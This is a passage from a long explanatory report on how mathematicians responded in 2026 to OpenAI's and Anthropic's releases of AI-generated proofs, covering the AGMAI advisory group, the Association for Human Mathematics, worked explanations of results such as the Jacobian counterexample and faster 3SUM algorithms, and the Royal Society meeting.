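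The members take no payment and have no power over decisions at any company. Wood said they would advise any AI company that wanted help, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Math Professor Joins Independent Group Advising AI Companies on Research Standards* (2026). They can publish their recommendations, offer OpenAI unsolicited advice and comment on the company's effect on mathematics. But they do not advise on the pace of its internal progress, according to El Comercio's *OpenAI reúne a un grupo de matemáticos de élite tras la polémica*.

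The day after the launch, Hairer (2026) responded in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* to what he called a torrent of misinformation. He wrote that only the group's nine members take part in its discussions, and that they have signed nothing limiting what they say in public, apart from the obvious confidentiality requirements. He also acknowledged that nine people can't represent all mathematicians, that the companies can ignore them, and that it would be naive to think the companies won't use the group's words for publicity.

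He joined anyway, mainly because he had signed the medallists' letter, which called on AI companies to address the problems it described. He argued that mathematicians could hardly keep objecting to a company's behaviour if they refused to answer when it asked how to do better. He also thought a refusal would give OpenAI an easy publicity win by making mathematicians look like "out of touch luddites".

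In a comment under the post, Jerome Buzzi asked what the advice was for, since companies that cared about academic standards could easily have hired mathematicians to explain them. Antoine Chambert-Loir of Université Paris Cité told the French magazine Revue21 that the group's members had been recruited privately and represented nobody, and that the International Mathematical Union was the right place for such a discussion. A younger mathematician, whom the magazine calls Léon, compared the group to ants sending an ambassador to the humans.

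Chambert-Loir is right that the union would have had a better claim to speak for the field. But it would probably have been much slower. Agreeing on the Leiden Declaration took several months, whereas AGMAI published its recommendations eight days after its launch, when OpenAI already had more than 100 unpublished results.

### What AGMAI asked for

AGMAI first asked mathematicians how a company in OpenAI's position should release its results, and more than 600 replied. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), dated 29 September, reports that "a clear plurality" of them supported AGMAI's recommendations. A plurality need not be a majority, and the respondents chose to take part, so the survey shows that the recommendations had real support but does not show how most mathematicians felt.

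The document opens with a request that the companies "stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models", meaning models that other researchers cannot use. The Indian Express' *'Mathematicians did not ask for this'* reports the group's concern that such testing could create a two-tier system in which the companies outpace everyone else and shut mathematicians out of their own subject. The request is also closely related to the pace of OpenAI's internal progress, the one matter outside AGMAI's remit.

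The group expected the testing to continue, so the rest of the document concerns what companies should do with the results. It starts from the old rule that authors are supposed to understand their paper, to have checked it themselves and to take responsibility for it. After a major result, they also travel to other universities to explain it and answer questions. Someone who prompts an AI may be unable to do any of this. If a mathematician fully understands an AI-generated proof, AGMAI wants that person to post it, submit it to a journal and give talks in the usual way. If nobody understands it, AGMAI wants the company to publish it as soon as possible, along with information about how the model found it, and to pay for the work of understanding it, without directing that work or deciding who gets the money.

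### What OpenAI did a week later

The table compares the main recommendations with what OpenAI had done by mid-October.

| What AGMAI asked for | What OpenAI did | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on private models | Declined, saying it needs the tests to develop research tools | The whole request |
| Search the literature and credit earlier ideas | Included citations and promised better ones in future releases | Some relevant sources, such as the Alman and Li paper on matrix multiplication |
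| Write each proof clearly, with a friendly introduction and standard terms | Laid the manuscripts out like research papers | Clear explanations in many of them |
| Use a repository that no AI company controls, with permanent identifiers and a record of changes | Used its own GitHub repository, kept old versions and published change logs | Independent control, though it was looking at alternatives |
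| Avoid using the results as marketing | Published a one-page announcement with no theorem names | Nothing clear-cut, although so large a release attracts publicity anyway |
| For each result, publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost | Published prompts and summaries for ten results, and one average for computing | The model's name, the other prompts and summaries, and the time and cost of each result |
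| Formalise proofs as far as possible and state which ones have a formalisation | Supplied Lean files for many results, with a catalogue | Lean proofs for more than half of the results, and some catalogue entries |
| Explain how AI came to be used on each problem, how the company chose the problems and how many comparable ones the model failed to solve | Gave a total of about 4,000 attempts and described its usual procedure | How it chose the problems, and which ones the model failed to solve |
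| Fund the work of understanding through independent non-profit bodies | Promised workshops on 6 October and pledged $5 million through a foundation on 15 October | Any sum of money in the original announcement |

Press accounts of these gaps vary. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* reported that OpenAI had released no prompts, but the repository contains ten. It also reported that 300 results had been formalised, which suggests that Infobae's 42% was a share of the manuscripts, not of the result families.

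OpenAI had only a week between the recommendations and the release, which might explain some of the omissions. Formalising hundreds of proofs is a large job, and AGMAI accepted that a company might have to publish first and formalise later. But publishing prompts that a company already has on file takes very little work. OpenAI may have considered the prompts commercially sensitive, because they could show competitors how to get such results from a model, but it has not given that as a reason.

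AGMAI pointed out that a language model can easily improve a first draft and said the companies should do this themselves before publishing. On the night of the release, Dana Moshkovitz asked OpenAI's Astra model what one central device in the Unique Games manuscript was supposed to achieve, because she couldn't find a clear account of it. In messages that Aaronson published, she wrote that Astra supplied one "by combining claims from all over the paper". OpenAI could have used the same model to add that explanation to the manuscript.

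OpenAI responded to such complaints mostly by promising to improve the citations, explanations and presentation in later releases and to keep revising its standards as mathematicians commented. It openly disagreed with AGMAI only on private testing.

The company came closest to following the advice on funding. On 15 October the Simons Foundation, an American charity that supports mathematics and science, announced a $15 million programme of money and resources to help mathematicians deal with AI. OpenAI and Anthropic each committed $5 million, according to NDTV's *Simons Foundation, Anthropic, OpenAI Commit Rs 142 Crore To Help Mathematicians* (2026). The foundation will manage and award the funding, partly through an open call for proposals. AGMAI had asked for this separation between the companies and the management of the funding. Both companies will also give the funded researchers access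 to AI tools and computing.

OpenAI's share is about $13,000 per result family. The money could pay for good workshops on the most famous theorems but is unlikely to cover years of specialists' time on the rest.

AGMAI issued a statement on the evening of the release. According to ČT24, citing the New York Times, it said that publication only began the work of understanding the results and making them part of mathematical knowledge. Wood added by email that the group wanted standards that would make AI companies' results intelligible and useful to mathematicians. This was a mild response, given that OpenAI had just turned down the group's first request. A young French mathematician told Revue21 that AGMAI had achieved nothing concrete. That seems too harsh, because the Simons arrangement closely matches AGMAI's advice, but OpenAI did not grant the request the group put first.

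### The Association for Human Mathematics

The sharpest public criticism came the next day from the Association for Human Mathematics, which mathematicians had founded at the end of the summer. Its members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies or publish AI-generated mathematical writing. The association had 752 members at the time, according to The Indian Express, and more than a thousand by late November. More than 8,000 people had endorsed the medallists' letter by then, but signing it is a much smaller commitment than taking the pledge.

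The Association for Human Mathematics writes in its *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." It accuses OpenAI of claiming legitimacy from AGMAI while ignoring AGMAI's central position on private testing. It calls the publication of more than 700 files at once "not a demonstration of scholarship, but a demonstration of power". The group denies that the release advances mathematics and urges mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

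The association gives its wider reasons on its website, quoted in La Nación's *Más de 800 matemáticos cuestionan a OpenAI*. Its members believe that mathematical progress depends on expertise that people acquire by writing and thinking rigorously, and that automated mathematics removes their chances to acquire it. They also cite the large number of AI-assisted papers reaching journals and the AI industry's effects on society and the environment. Naomi Sweeting of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, one of the first to join, told Revue21 that mathematics for her means spending months stuck on a problem, and that she wants to understand how to reach the answer rather than be given it.

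Aaronson replied that the association speaks only for its members. He said its complaint that nobody had asked for the work was like the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy asking Srinivasa Ramanujan, the self-taught mathematician he championed, who had wanted all his strange new identities. He argued that anyone may try to solve an open problem, even "a hated corporation", and that a ban would be impossible to enforce once ordinary subscribers have similar models. In his view, mathematicians who want others to leave their problems alone are defending their careers and have not shown that the public would benefit.

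Aaronson has the stronger argument about the right to solve problems, because mathematicians publish open problems so that others will try them. But the position he argues against is cruder than the association's. The association's concern about training also matters to the public, since society needs people who can judge whether a piece of mathematics is sound. Aaronson himself wants to keep human understanding at the centre of the subject and thinks mathematicians should press AI companies to behave better.

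The two sides also disagree about what AGMAI had asked for. Aaronson wrote that OpenAI released the results on its advisers' recommendation, while the association accused the company of defying them. Both are partly right, because AGMAI wanted companies to stop producing results in private and to publish the ones they already had as soon as possible. OpenAI rejected the first recommendation and followed the second.

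The association's claim that the release does not advance mathematics looks weaker now than it did on 7 October, because other mathematicians extended the theorems on the zeta function and matrix multiplication within weeks. The claim is easier to defend for the many manuscripts that hardly anyone has read.

### What Terence Tao said

The appeal to stop working with OpenAI came from the association, but some readers thought it was Tao's. He had reposted the association's statement on his blog, where it was labelled a guest post and signed by the association. TechRadar's *Has OpenAI started the 'mathpocalypse'?* reported that he had called on colleagues to abandon their projects with the company and was leading the opposition, though the same article says further down that he shared the statement.

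He does not necessarily agree with the texts he reposts on his blog. Two weeks earlier he had reposted Hairer's defence of joining AGMAI, which gives nearly the opposite advice about dealing with AI companies. He also noted that he had used AI to format the association's statement for the blog, though the association's members would presumably not have used AI for this.

EconoTimes' *Terence Tao Says OpenAI Math Release Disrupted Junior Researchers' Work* (2026) summarises an interview with Tao published on 15 October. He had looked at about ten of the papers and found a few of the ideas inventive, but much of the material hard to understand. He called the theorem on the zeta function the biggest advance on the Riemann hypothesis in five decades. He criticised the race between AI companies, which he thinks they put ahead of safety and human understanding, but EconoTimes does not report that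 he called for a boycott.

Tao's main complaint was about the effect on junior researchers. Students and postdoctoral researchers learn their trade by working on moderately difficult problems, and solving one shows employers what they can do. The release disrupted some of their projects, and OpenAI had not warned people working on the same problems. Tao fears that mathematicians will now keep promising questions to themselves in case an AI solves them first. He had voiced the same worry about famous problems after the Navier–Stokes announcement, but doctoral students may now have reason to keep quiet about minor ones too.

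Warning mathematicians in advance would have been difficult. OpenAI's announcement of 21 September had not named the problems, so a student who was worried could not check whether theirs was included. A public list would have let students check, but it might also have started a race. In the days before the release, rumours alone had mathematicians hurrying to publish their own AI-assisted work before OpenAI did, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. Private warnings would have avoided the race, but OpenAI would have needed to know who was working on what, which mathematicians are now reluctant to share.

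Tao expects mathematics to move towards larger, more industrial collaborations, but he wants students to keep learning the traditional methods, as children learn arithmetic before they use calculators. For now, he does little mathematics himself. "I'm on a war footing," he told Bumiller during a workshop at his university (*Why one of the world’s greatest mathematicians is on a ‘war footing’*).

### Researchers whose problems were solved

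The day after the release, Hugo Duminil-Copin, a French Fields medallist who had signed the September letter, said on the radio station France Inter that he had wept loudly enough to wake his daughter. Revue21 quotes him as saying OpenAI had annihilated his field of research.

His later view is more hopeful. He told the Guardian that many of the problems he was working on had been solved at once, but that he recovered quickly. According to the Greek news site ot.gr's report of the interview, he compared himself to someone whose house has been destroyed, who will naturally cry but can still build another just as beautiful. He thinks mathematicians could now spend more time explaining what they know to other scientists, teachers and the public.

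Duminil-Copin remained critical of the companies. He said they want to prove they can replace mathematicians because they have a product to sell, and that society will have to decide how much it values people's identity as thinking beings. He already has a Fields Medal and a secure reputation, so he can start again without much harm to his career. According to Tom's Hardware, Tristan Buckmaster told Business Insider that the release had wiped out some early-career mathematicians' entire research programmes. Some of them also feared they had contributed to this by using AI tools in their own work.

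Moshkovitz complained about the writing, but her reaction to losing her problem was mixed. Aaronson writes that she could at least feel vindicated, because she had always believed the Unique Games Conjecture while many of her colleagues doubted it. She also thought mathematics might become "heavenly" for people with creative ideas if AI helped check and carry them out.

### Praise for the results

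The enthusiastic responses were mostly about the theorems, and they don't contradict the complaints about how OpenAI released them. Alex Kontorovich said the zeta function result would have earned a human an instant Fields Medal. In the same series of posts, he said he had expected the model to widen the region known to contain no zeros a little, which he would already have considered a massive breakthrough. The result instead gave a zero-free strip of fixed width at every height, which he called "Insane" in one of the posts that thezvi reproduces. It is hard to disagree with him if the theorem is judged by the standard he would apply to a person.

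Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, compared the new exponent for matrix multiplication to Bob Beamon's long jump at the 1968 Olympics, which beat the world record by 55 centimetres in an event where records usually improve by only a few. Isaac Kim, who works on quantum information, described a "shocking list" of solved problems in his area. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor, called 6 October "obviously the most significant moment in mathematical history", although his dispute with OpenAI over Navier–Stokes had begun only a month earlier.

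Aaronson called the release a cave of treasures and the day one of the biggest in the history of mathematics. One of the results answers a question that he and Greg Kuperberg posed in 2007. They asked whether a quantum computer could quickly carry out any operation on its quantum bits if it could consult the right oracle, an imaginary device that instantly answers yes-or-no questions. Most experts expected the answer to be no, but the manuscript proves that it is yes. The proof doesn't provide an efficient way to build the oracle, and Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results. He expected uses to follow once mathematicians understood the ideas behind the results, and he gave this as another reason to keep human understanding at the centre of mathematics.

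## What had Anthropic announced, and how did its approach differ?

Levent Alpöge, who praised the October release so highly, had announced several of the year's biggest results. His employer, Anthropic, had been competing with OpenAI over mathematics since the spring. Anthropic was behind at first. Liu records that days after OpenAI disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos had independently found a slightly weaker disproof. From July, Anthropic was often the first to announce a result. The table lists its main announcements and includes a row for the Royal Society meeting to show which ones came early enough to have influenced it.

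| Date in 2026 | Result | Presented by | Published as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 July | Counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture (algebra) | Alpöge | A formula in a social media post |
| 28 July | Attacks on HAWK and a weakened version of AES (cryptography) | Anthropic | An article, with prompts |
| 12 August | Hadamard matrices of twelve new sizes (combinatorics) | Alpöge, Reynolds-Haertle and Voinov | The matrices, without a method |
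| 5 October | Faster algorithms for 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths (computer science) | Alman and Vassilevska Williams | A research paper |
| 26 October | Faster algorithm for 3-SAT (computer science) | "Claude (Anthropic)" | A preprint |
| 29 October | *Royal Society meeting* | | |
| 20 November | Riemann hypothesis (number theory) | Alpöge | Lean code and a four-page note |
| 20 November | Blowup without an outside force (fluid equations) | Buckmaster and Alpöge, with Coiculescu on the Euler equations | Proofs, with Lean code |

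### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map turns one list of numbers into another of the same length, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. For example, one such map sends (x, y) to (x, y + x²), and another reverses it by sending (u, v) to (u, v − u²). Under the Jacobian conjecture, a simple test shows whether such a reverse map exists.

The test uses the Jacobian determinant, which measures how much a map stretches or squashes space near a point. To find it, you put the rates at which each output changes with each input in a square table and combine them by a standard rule. In the example, the table has the rows (1, 0) and (2x, 1), and the rule gives 1 × 1 − 0 × 2x = 1 at every point. If the determinant is zero somewhere, the map flattens space there and no polynomial map can reverse it. Near a point where the determinant isn't zero, the map sends different points to different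 places, so it can be reversed there.

A polynomial that is never zero over the complex numbers must be constant, so the conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller stated in 1939, is that every polynomial map whose Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant has a polynomial inverse. If it were true, a polynomial map that is invertible near every point would be invertible as a whole.

Mathematicians spent decades trying to prove this, and Stephen Smale put it on his 1998 list of 18 problems for the next century. On 19 July, the day of the football World Cup final, Alpöge posted a counterexample 216 characters long, according to a report that Human Progress quotes. He had found it with Claude Fable 5, a model the public could already use, after another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, prompted the question. The map has three inputs and three outputs:

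f₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

f₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

f₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Checking it takes two calculations. The first is to confirm that the determinant is the same everywhere. Multiplying out the whole expression by hand is tedious, though a computer algebra program does it at once. On the slice where y = 0 it is short enough to follow, and the rates of change there are:

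| | As x changes | As y changes | As z changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 0 | 3xz | 1 |
| f₂ | 3z | 1 + 6x²z | 3x |
| f₃ | 2 − 3x²z | −3x² | −x³ |

The standard rule gives (18x²z − 18x⁴z²) + (−2 − 18x²z + 18x⁴z²). The terms containing x or z cancel, leaving −2. The full calculation also gives −2 when y is not zero.

The second calculation shows that different points end up in the same place. Take x = 1, y = −3/2 and z = 13/2. Then xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2, and the outputs are:

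f₁ = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

f₂ = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

f₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

The map also sends (0, 0, −1/4) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0). You can check the first by setting x and y to zero. An inverse would have to send (−1/4, 0, 0) back to three different points, so there is no inverse. *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) gives these three points and adds that the example works for any larger number of variables, because the map can leave the extra ones unchanged. The conjecture for two variables is still open.

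Others had verified the result by the time Kevin Buzzard woke up in London the next morning, Roytburg (2026) reported in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*. In a paper dated 20 July, *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked it using Isabelle, a proof checker similar to Lean.

Mathematicians needed only a few more days to understand why the map works. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) reports that Gallagher produced an infinite family of similar maps on 20 July, and that Speyer explained the geometry on 23 July. The map sweeps out the tangent lines of a plane curve, and several tangents can cross at one point, so different inputs can reach the same output. Gao used this picture to build counterexamples in every dimension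 above two, including maps that send as many points as you like to a typical output. By September, van den Essen (2026), who had written a book on the conjecture, had published a route to a counterexample by elementary methods in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

### The Hadamard matrices

A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of plus and minus signs in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. The rows + + + +, + − + −, + + − − and + − − + make one of size 4. Apart from sizes 1 and 2, the size has to be a multiple of 4, and the Hadamard conjecture is that every multiple of 4 is possible. Since 2005, the smallest size for which nobody had found one had been 668.

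On 12 August Alpöge, Saul Reynolds-Haertle and Philippe Voinov announced Hadamard matrices for size 668 and for the eleven other missing sizes below 2,000. *Complex Hadamard Matrices* (2026) notes that they used Claude. The Hadamard conjecture remains open because it covers infinitely many sizes.

These matrices are as easy to check as the Jacobian counterexample. For size 668, a computer has to compare 222,778 pairs of rows and confirm that each pair agrees in 334 positions. *Recent progress in the construction of Hadamard matrices* (Egan, Kotsireas and colleagues, 2026) verified all twelve matrices. But the announcement consisted of one long string of signs and a short program for assembling it into matrices, and did not explain how they were found.

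Geordie Williamson of the University of Sydney contrasted the two results in the Guardian, according to ot.gr. The Jacobian counterexample, which came from a weekend's work with an AI, showed mathematicians that they had been approaching the problem in the wrong way, and they understood it quickly. The Hadamard matrices, which came a month later, were a huge advance but gave no sign of how they had been found. Williamson and two colleagues had published their own search for Hadamard matrices in 2026, guided by an AI model trained for the purpose, which reached size 252.

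The difference is partly in the objects. The Jacobian formula is short and repeats expressions such as 1 + xy, which gave specialists a pattern to work from. A string of signs looks random, and a string that works for size 668 doesn't help with size 2,396, the smallest size still missing.

Egan and colleagues have since recovered some of what the announcement left out. Apart from a border, each matrix is made of four blocks, and a single sequence of signs determines each block. At size 668, each sequence has 166 signs, so the search had to find 664 signs instead of all 446,224. That is still far too many to try every combination. At five of the other sizes, the sequences spread their variation across frequencies much more evenly than typical solutions do, which suggests that the search was restricted to sequences of that kind. There is no such clue at size 668. The team also constructed matrices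 at sixteen larger sizes that were open in the published literature, so the announcement led to new mathematics, although Williamson's complaint about the method still holds.

### 3SUM and shortest paths

Anthropic was also testing Claude on cryptography. On 28 July it announced that Claude Mythos had found mathematical flaws in HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, and in a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. According to Anthropic's article, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes on his blog, neither flaw affects today's computer systems. Anthropic also published the researchers' prompts. In one, a researcher complains that models tend to think a problem is impossible "so they don't try". OpenAI's standard prompt seems designed to overcome the same difficulty.

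Similar work led to the result of 5 October. An Anthropic employee asked an internal model to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions that are secure only if a certain search problem is hard. The model instead found a faster way to solve that search problem. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) shows that the same method speeds up two of the most studied problems in computer science.

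The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero. The textbook algorithm takes about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem, or APSP, is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points, and its textbook algorithm takes about n³ steps. After decades of tiny improvements, researchers had adopted the hypotheses that nobody could lower either exponent. The new algorithms lower them to 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP.

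In practice this saves almost nothing. For a billion numbers, n² is only about 1.7% larger than n^1.9992, and that ignores constant factors, which could easily cancel the gain. The result matters because so many others depended on the two hypotheses. Researchers had proved for many problems that a much faster algorithm would also give a faster algorithm for 3SUM or APSP, and took this as evidence that those problems were hard. Fischer (2026), in *Beyond 3SUM-Hardness for Geometric Problems*, points out that the proofs are still correct but no longer provide such evidence. Alman and Vassilevska Williams are more optimistic, because each proof also shows how to turn a fast algorithm for one problem into a fast algorithm for another, so one new method speeds up many problems at once.

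The method multiplies a tall, thin matrix by a short, wide one when the user wants only a small share of the product's N² entries. Computing those entries one by one is slow, while the standard fast methods compute all N². The new algorithm starts from a fast method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982 and leaves out the operations that contribute only to unwanted entries. This works because of special features of the algebraic identity behind Coppersmith's method. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried the same approach with other identities and failed.

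They also describe how the result reached them. The model produced 16 million tokens of output in a session without any human input. In September Anthropic shared the algorithm with them under a confidentiality agreement, offered them compensation and gave them access to the public version of Claude. They simplified and strengthened the algorithm, worked out further consequences and wrote a paper for which they take full responsibility. Anthropic used an internal model to check the main results in Lean only after they had written the paper.

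On 17 November, Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026) published a different algorithm for 3SUM in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* and extended the approach to sums of five, seven or any other fixed odd number of terms.

Anthropic's last result before the meeting duplicated one of OpenAI's. The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether n yes-or-no variables can satisfy a list of short conditions. There are 2ⁿ combinations to try, and the exponential time hypothesis was that every algorithm for this problem needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with n. Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI announced a disproof on 26 October, and the paper was first dated 17 October. Anthropic's algorithm is dated 26 October, and *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) cites its author as "Claude (Anthropic)". The dates do not show whether Anthropic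 already had a proof or produced one after hearing about OpenAI's. Within days, other researchers were calculating how large a problem would have to be before either algorithm was faster than trying every combination.

### What came after the meeting

Anthropic's most famous result was still in progress when mathematicians gathered at the Royal Society. In August, an unreleased version of Claude raised the proportion of the zeta function's zeros known to lie on Riemann's line above the previous record of 41.6%. Anthropic called this an unintended by-product of a request to settle the whole hypothesis. On 20 November, Alpöge announced a full proof. Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026) describes a timeline in his note that runs from 6 October to 16 November. OpenAI released its 7/8 theorem on the same function on 6 October, but the timeline alone does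 not show whether that theorem influenced the proof.

The proof draws on a version of the hypothesis that mathematicians settled long ago, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. A classic argument for that version depends on multiplicity, the number of times a zero counts. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, but at most ten if each counts ten times. Multiplicity is hard to find among the whole numbers, and Alpöge says Claude replaced it with a very long chain of operations called theta lifts. He had steered the work towards the right setting, but wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

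Alpöge released the proof as Lean code with a four-page note instead of a paper, explaining that it would have been inappropriate to post a "massive unreadable travesty of 'slop'". The code has about 17 million lines, roughly 700 times as many as OpenAI's formalisation of the theorem on colouring the plane. Several reports gave the length as 250,000 pages, a figure from a footnote in the note. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) says Alpöge later apologised for a joke about it, so the line count is the better measure.

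The day after the announcement, the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, two organisations that support Lean and its library, certified the statement and the proof. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem matched the library's standard version of the hypothesis, and separate programs checked the proof. The certificate covers the classical hypothesis, but Alpöge says the argument also proves the generalised one for Dirichlet L-functions. If so, it also supersedes the rest of OpenAI's 7/8 theorem.

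People will need much longer to understand the proof. Alex Kontorovich asked himself whether a successful computer check meant that he understood it and answered, "Not yet," according to an Associated Press story carried by Head Topics as *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude AI Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. He added that the computer checked proofs far more strictly than he did, so he would very probably accept one that passed, but he still had to do the work. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile expects a proof that people understand to complete a partial dictionary between branches of mathematics, "something like a Rosetta Stone", according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*.

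On the same day as the Riemann announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, whose dispute with OpenAI dated from September, released a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up with no outside force. OpenAI's September proof had left this case open. According to Liu, the new proof comes with a Lean library of about 600,000 lines. With Matei Coiculescu, the pair also proved an unforced blowup for the Euler equations, a result OpenAI's agents had found in September.

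### How the two companies compare

The companies differed more in how many problems they took on than in how much computing they used on each. Anthropic's 3SUM result took 16 million tokens, within the 1 to 20 million that Leech and colleagues estimated for an average result in OpenAI's October release. The 3SUM figure covers only the session that succeeded. In both cases an AI apparently worked alone for one long session. But OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and published hundreds of answers in one evening. Anthropic's results came from separate projects, each on one problem or a few related ones, so specialists had time to absorb the Jacobian counterexample before the next announcement.

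OpenAI's October manuscripts had no named authors, as Revue21's *Maths et IA* points out. Anthropic's results usually carried a person's name, though the 3-SAT paper did not. For 3SUM, Anthropic found two experts who understood the proof and would take responsibility for it, which is what AGMAI wanted from authors. Their paper clearly explains where the idea came from and what it changes, which few of OpenAI's manuscripts do.

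Terence Tao told The Observer that Anthropic pays mathematicians to formalise and write up solutions its models have found, and that this creates a new problem because the company chooses who writes the paper. Infobae's report of the remark included no reply from Anthropic. Alman and Vassilevska Williams disclose that the company offered them compensation, but do not say whether they accepted it.

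Tao's objection is serious even though Alman and Vassilevska Williams were obvious candidates, having tried a similar approach themselves. Other researchers will cite the paper for years, and a company decided whose names would be on it. The confidentiality agreement also meant that anyone else working on 3SUM in September did not know the problem was already solved. AGMAI had asked companies to pay for this kind of work without choosing who received the money. OpenAI's method avoids favouritism because anyone may rewrite its manuscripts, but nobody is responsible for explaining them. Anthropic's method produces better papers but would be hard to repeat for 372 result families.

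Neither company was consistent about when it released results. OpenAI had more than 100 results by 21 September and published them two weeks later. Anthropic kept the 3SUM algorithm private for at least several days while the paper was being written. But Alpöge posted the Jacobian counterexample after a weekend and the Riemann proof four days after the last entry in his timeline. The Riemann announcement came a day after Anthropic's shares began trading. He called the timing "horrible" and said the cynical explanation was false. Anthropic issued no public statement at first.

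Both companies rely on Lean, and Anthropic has used it at very different stages. People understood and rewrote the 3SUM argument before a computer checked it. A computer has also checked the argument for the Riemann hypothesis, but nobody yet fully understands it, James Maynard of Oxford said. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that over about eleven days in August, Claude produced a complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians had already proved. This showed that an AI could formalise a long argument from modern number theory, the field in which OpenAI's October results had the fewest Lean proofs.

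AGMAI's request that companies stop testing advanced problems on private models applies to Anthropic as much as to OpenAI. Internal versions of Claude produced the 3SUM algorithm and the Riemann proof, so outsiders could not repeat either experiment. Other mathematicians could put the same question to the model that produced the Jacobian counterexample, because it was sold to the public.

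## Did the release cause the Royal Society meeting?

Mathematicians met at the Royal Society on 29 October, 23 days after OpenAI's release. According to Infobae, The Observer, a British Sunday newspaper, reported that the meeting was motivated by OpenAI's publication a month earlier of solutions to 377 of the hardest problems in mathematics. Infobae doesn't attribute this explanation to either organiser. The interval was also closer to three weeks than a month, and OpenAI claims full solutions to only about 63% of the problems. The explanation could still be right despite these inaccuracies, but it reads like background added by a journalist, and the organisers' own reasons are better evidence.

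### Who organised the meeting and who came

Jonathan Keating, a vice-president of the Royal Society, and Ben Green organised the meeting, which was titled "Mathematics in the Age of AI". Both are mathematicians at Oxford and fellows of the Society. More than 300 mathematicians and others attended, according to the Society's introduction to its summary of the day, which the American computer scientist Richard DeMillo quotes in *The Royal Society recognizes the knowledge production problem* (2026) on the blog Number 10. The Guardian counted another 700 people online, according to ot.gr, while Plus Maths' *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?* (2026) puts the online audience at over 750.

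VietNamNet's *Nước mắt nhà toán học sau 'cơn bão' lời giải từ AI*, which also retells the Guardian's article, calls the meeting closed. That is misleading, because hundreds watched it live and the Society has posted a recording on YouTube, though the organisers may have restricted places in the hall.

Green opened the meeting, and Kevin Buzzard, the Lean expert from Imperial College London, gave one of the talks. Infobae says three Fields medallists took part. The speakers covered the use of AI to find and check proofs, the continuing importance of human understanding, and the consequences for publishing, recognition, research culture and early-career researchers. The meeting ended without a joint statement or a date for further talks with the AI companies. On 16 November the Society published its summary, which records a range of views, but the Society does not present it as a full record.

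The Observer described a narrower purpose. According to Infobae's version of its report, the mathematicians met because they feared that OpenAI and Anthropic would decide who could see their models' discoveries and would charge for access. That fear is not among the subjects in the Society's introduction, although it could easily have come up under publishing or research culture. Since the meeting covered many subjects and the reporter focused on one, the reporter may also have mentioned only one of several causes.

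### The reasons the organisers gave

The Society's introduction explains the meeting in general terms, citing "rapidly advancing AI capabilities" without mentioning OpenAI or any particular theorem. This is only weak evidence against The Observer's version, because a national academy would probably avoid blaming a company in an official summary, whatever the organisers' reasons were.

Plus Maths, a popular mathematics magazine, reported six days after the meeting that Green and Keating had convened it "in response to the recent events in the world of maths". According to ot.gr, the Guardian described the meeting as hastily called and prompted by a series of announcements of solutions to problems that had been open for decades or longer. Both publications therefore attribute the meeting to several events, which in the Guardian's account include the Navier–Stokes proof as well as the October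 release.

The best evidence for The Observer's version comes from Keating. He told the Guardian that mathematicians had felt caught in a deluge and almost besieged. In VietNamNet's fuller version of the remark, he explains that there were too many papers in too many areas of mathematics. OpenAI had published ten results in August and, according to Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods*, a single 166-page paper on Navier–Stokes in September. Only the October release, with its 722 manuscripts, fits Keating's description.

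The release also included a theorem about the Riemann zeta function, which Keating has spent much of his career studying. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026), he calls OpenAI's 7/8 theorem "a colossal shock" and says he never expected to see such a result proved in his lifetime. But he said this in November, after Anthropic had announced its proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, and he was talking about the mathematics. Neither remark shows when the decision to hold a meeting was made, and someone who had started organising one in September would have felt just as besieged in October.

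### What had already alarmed mathematicians

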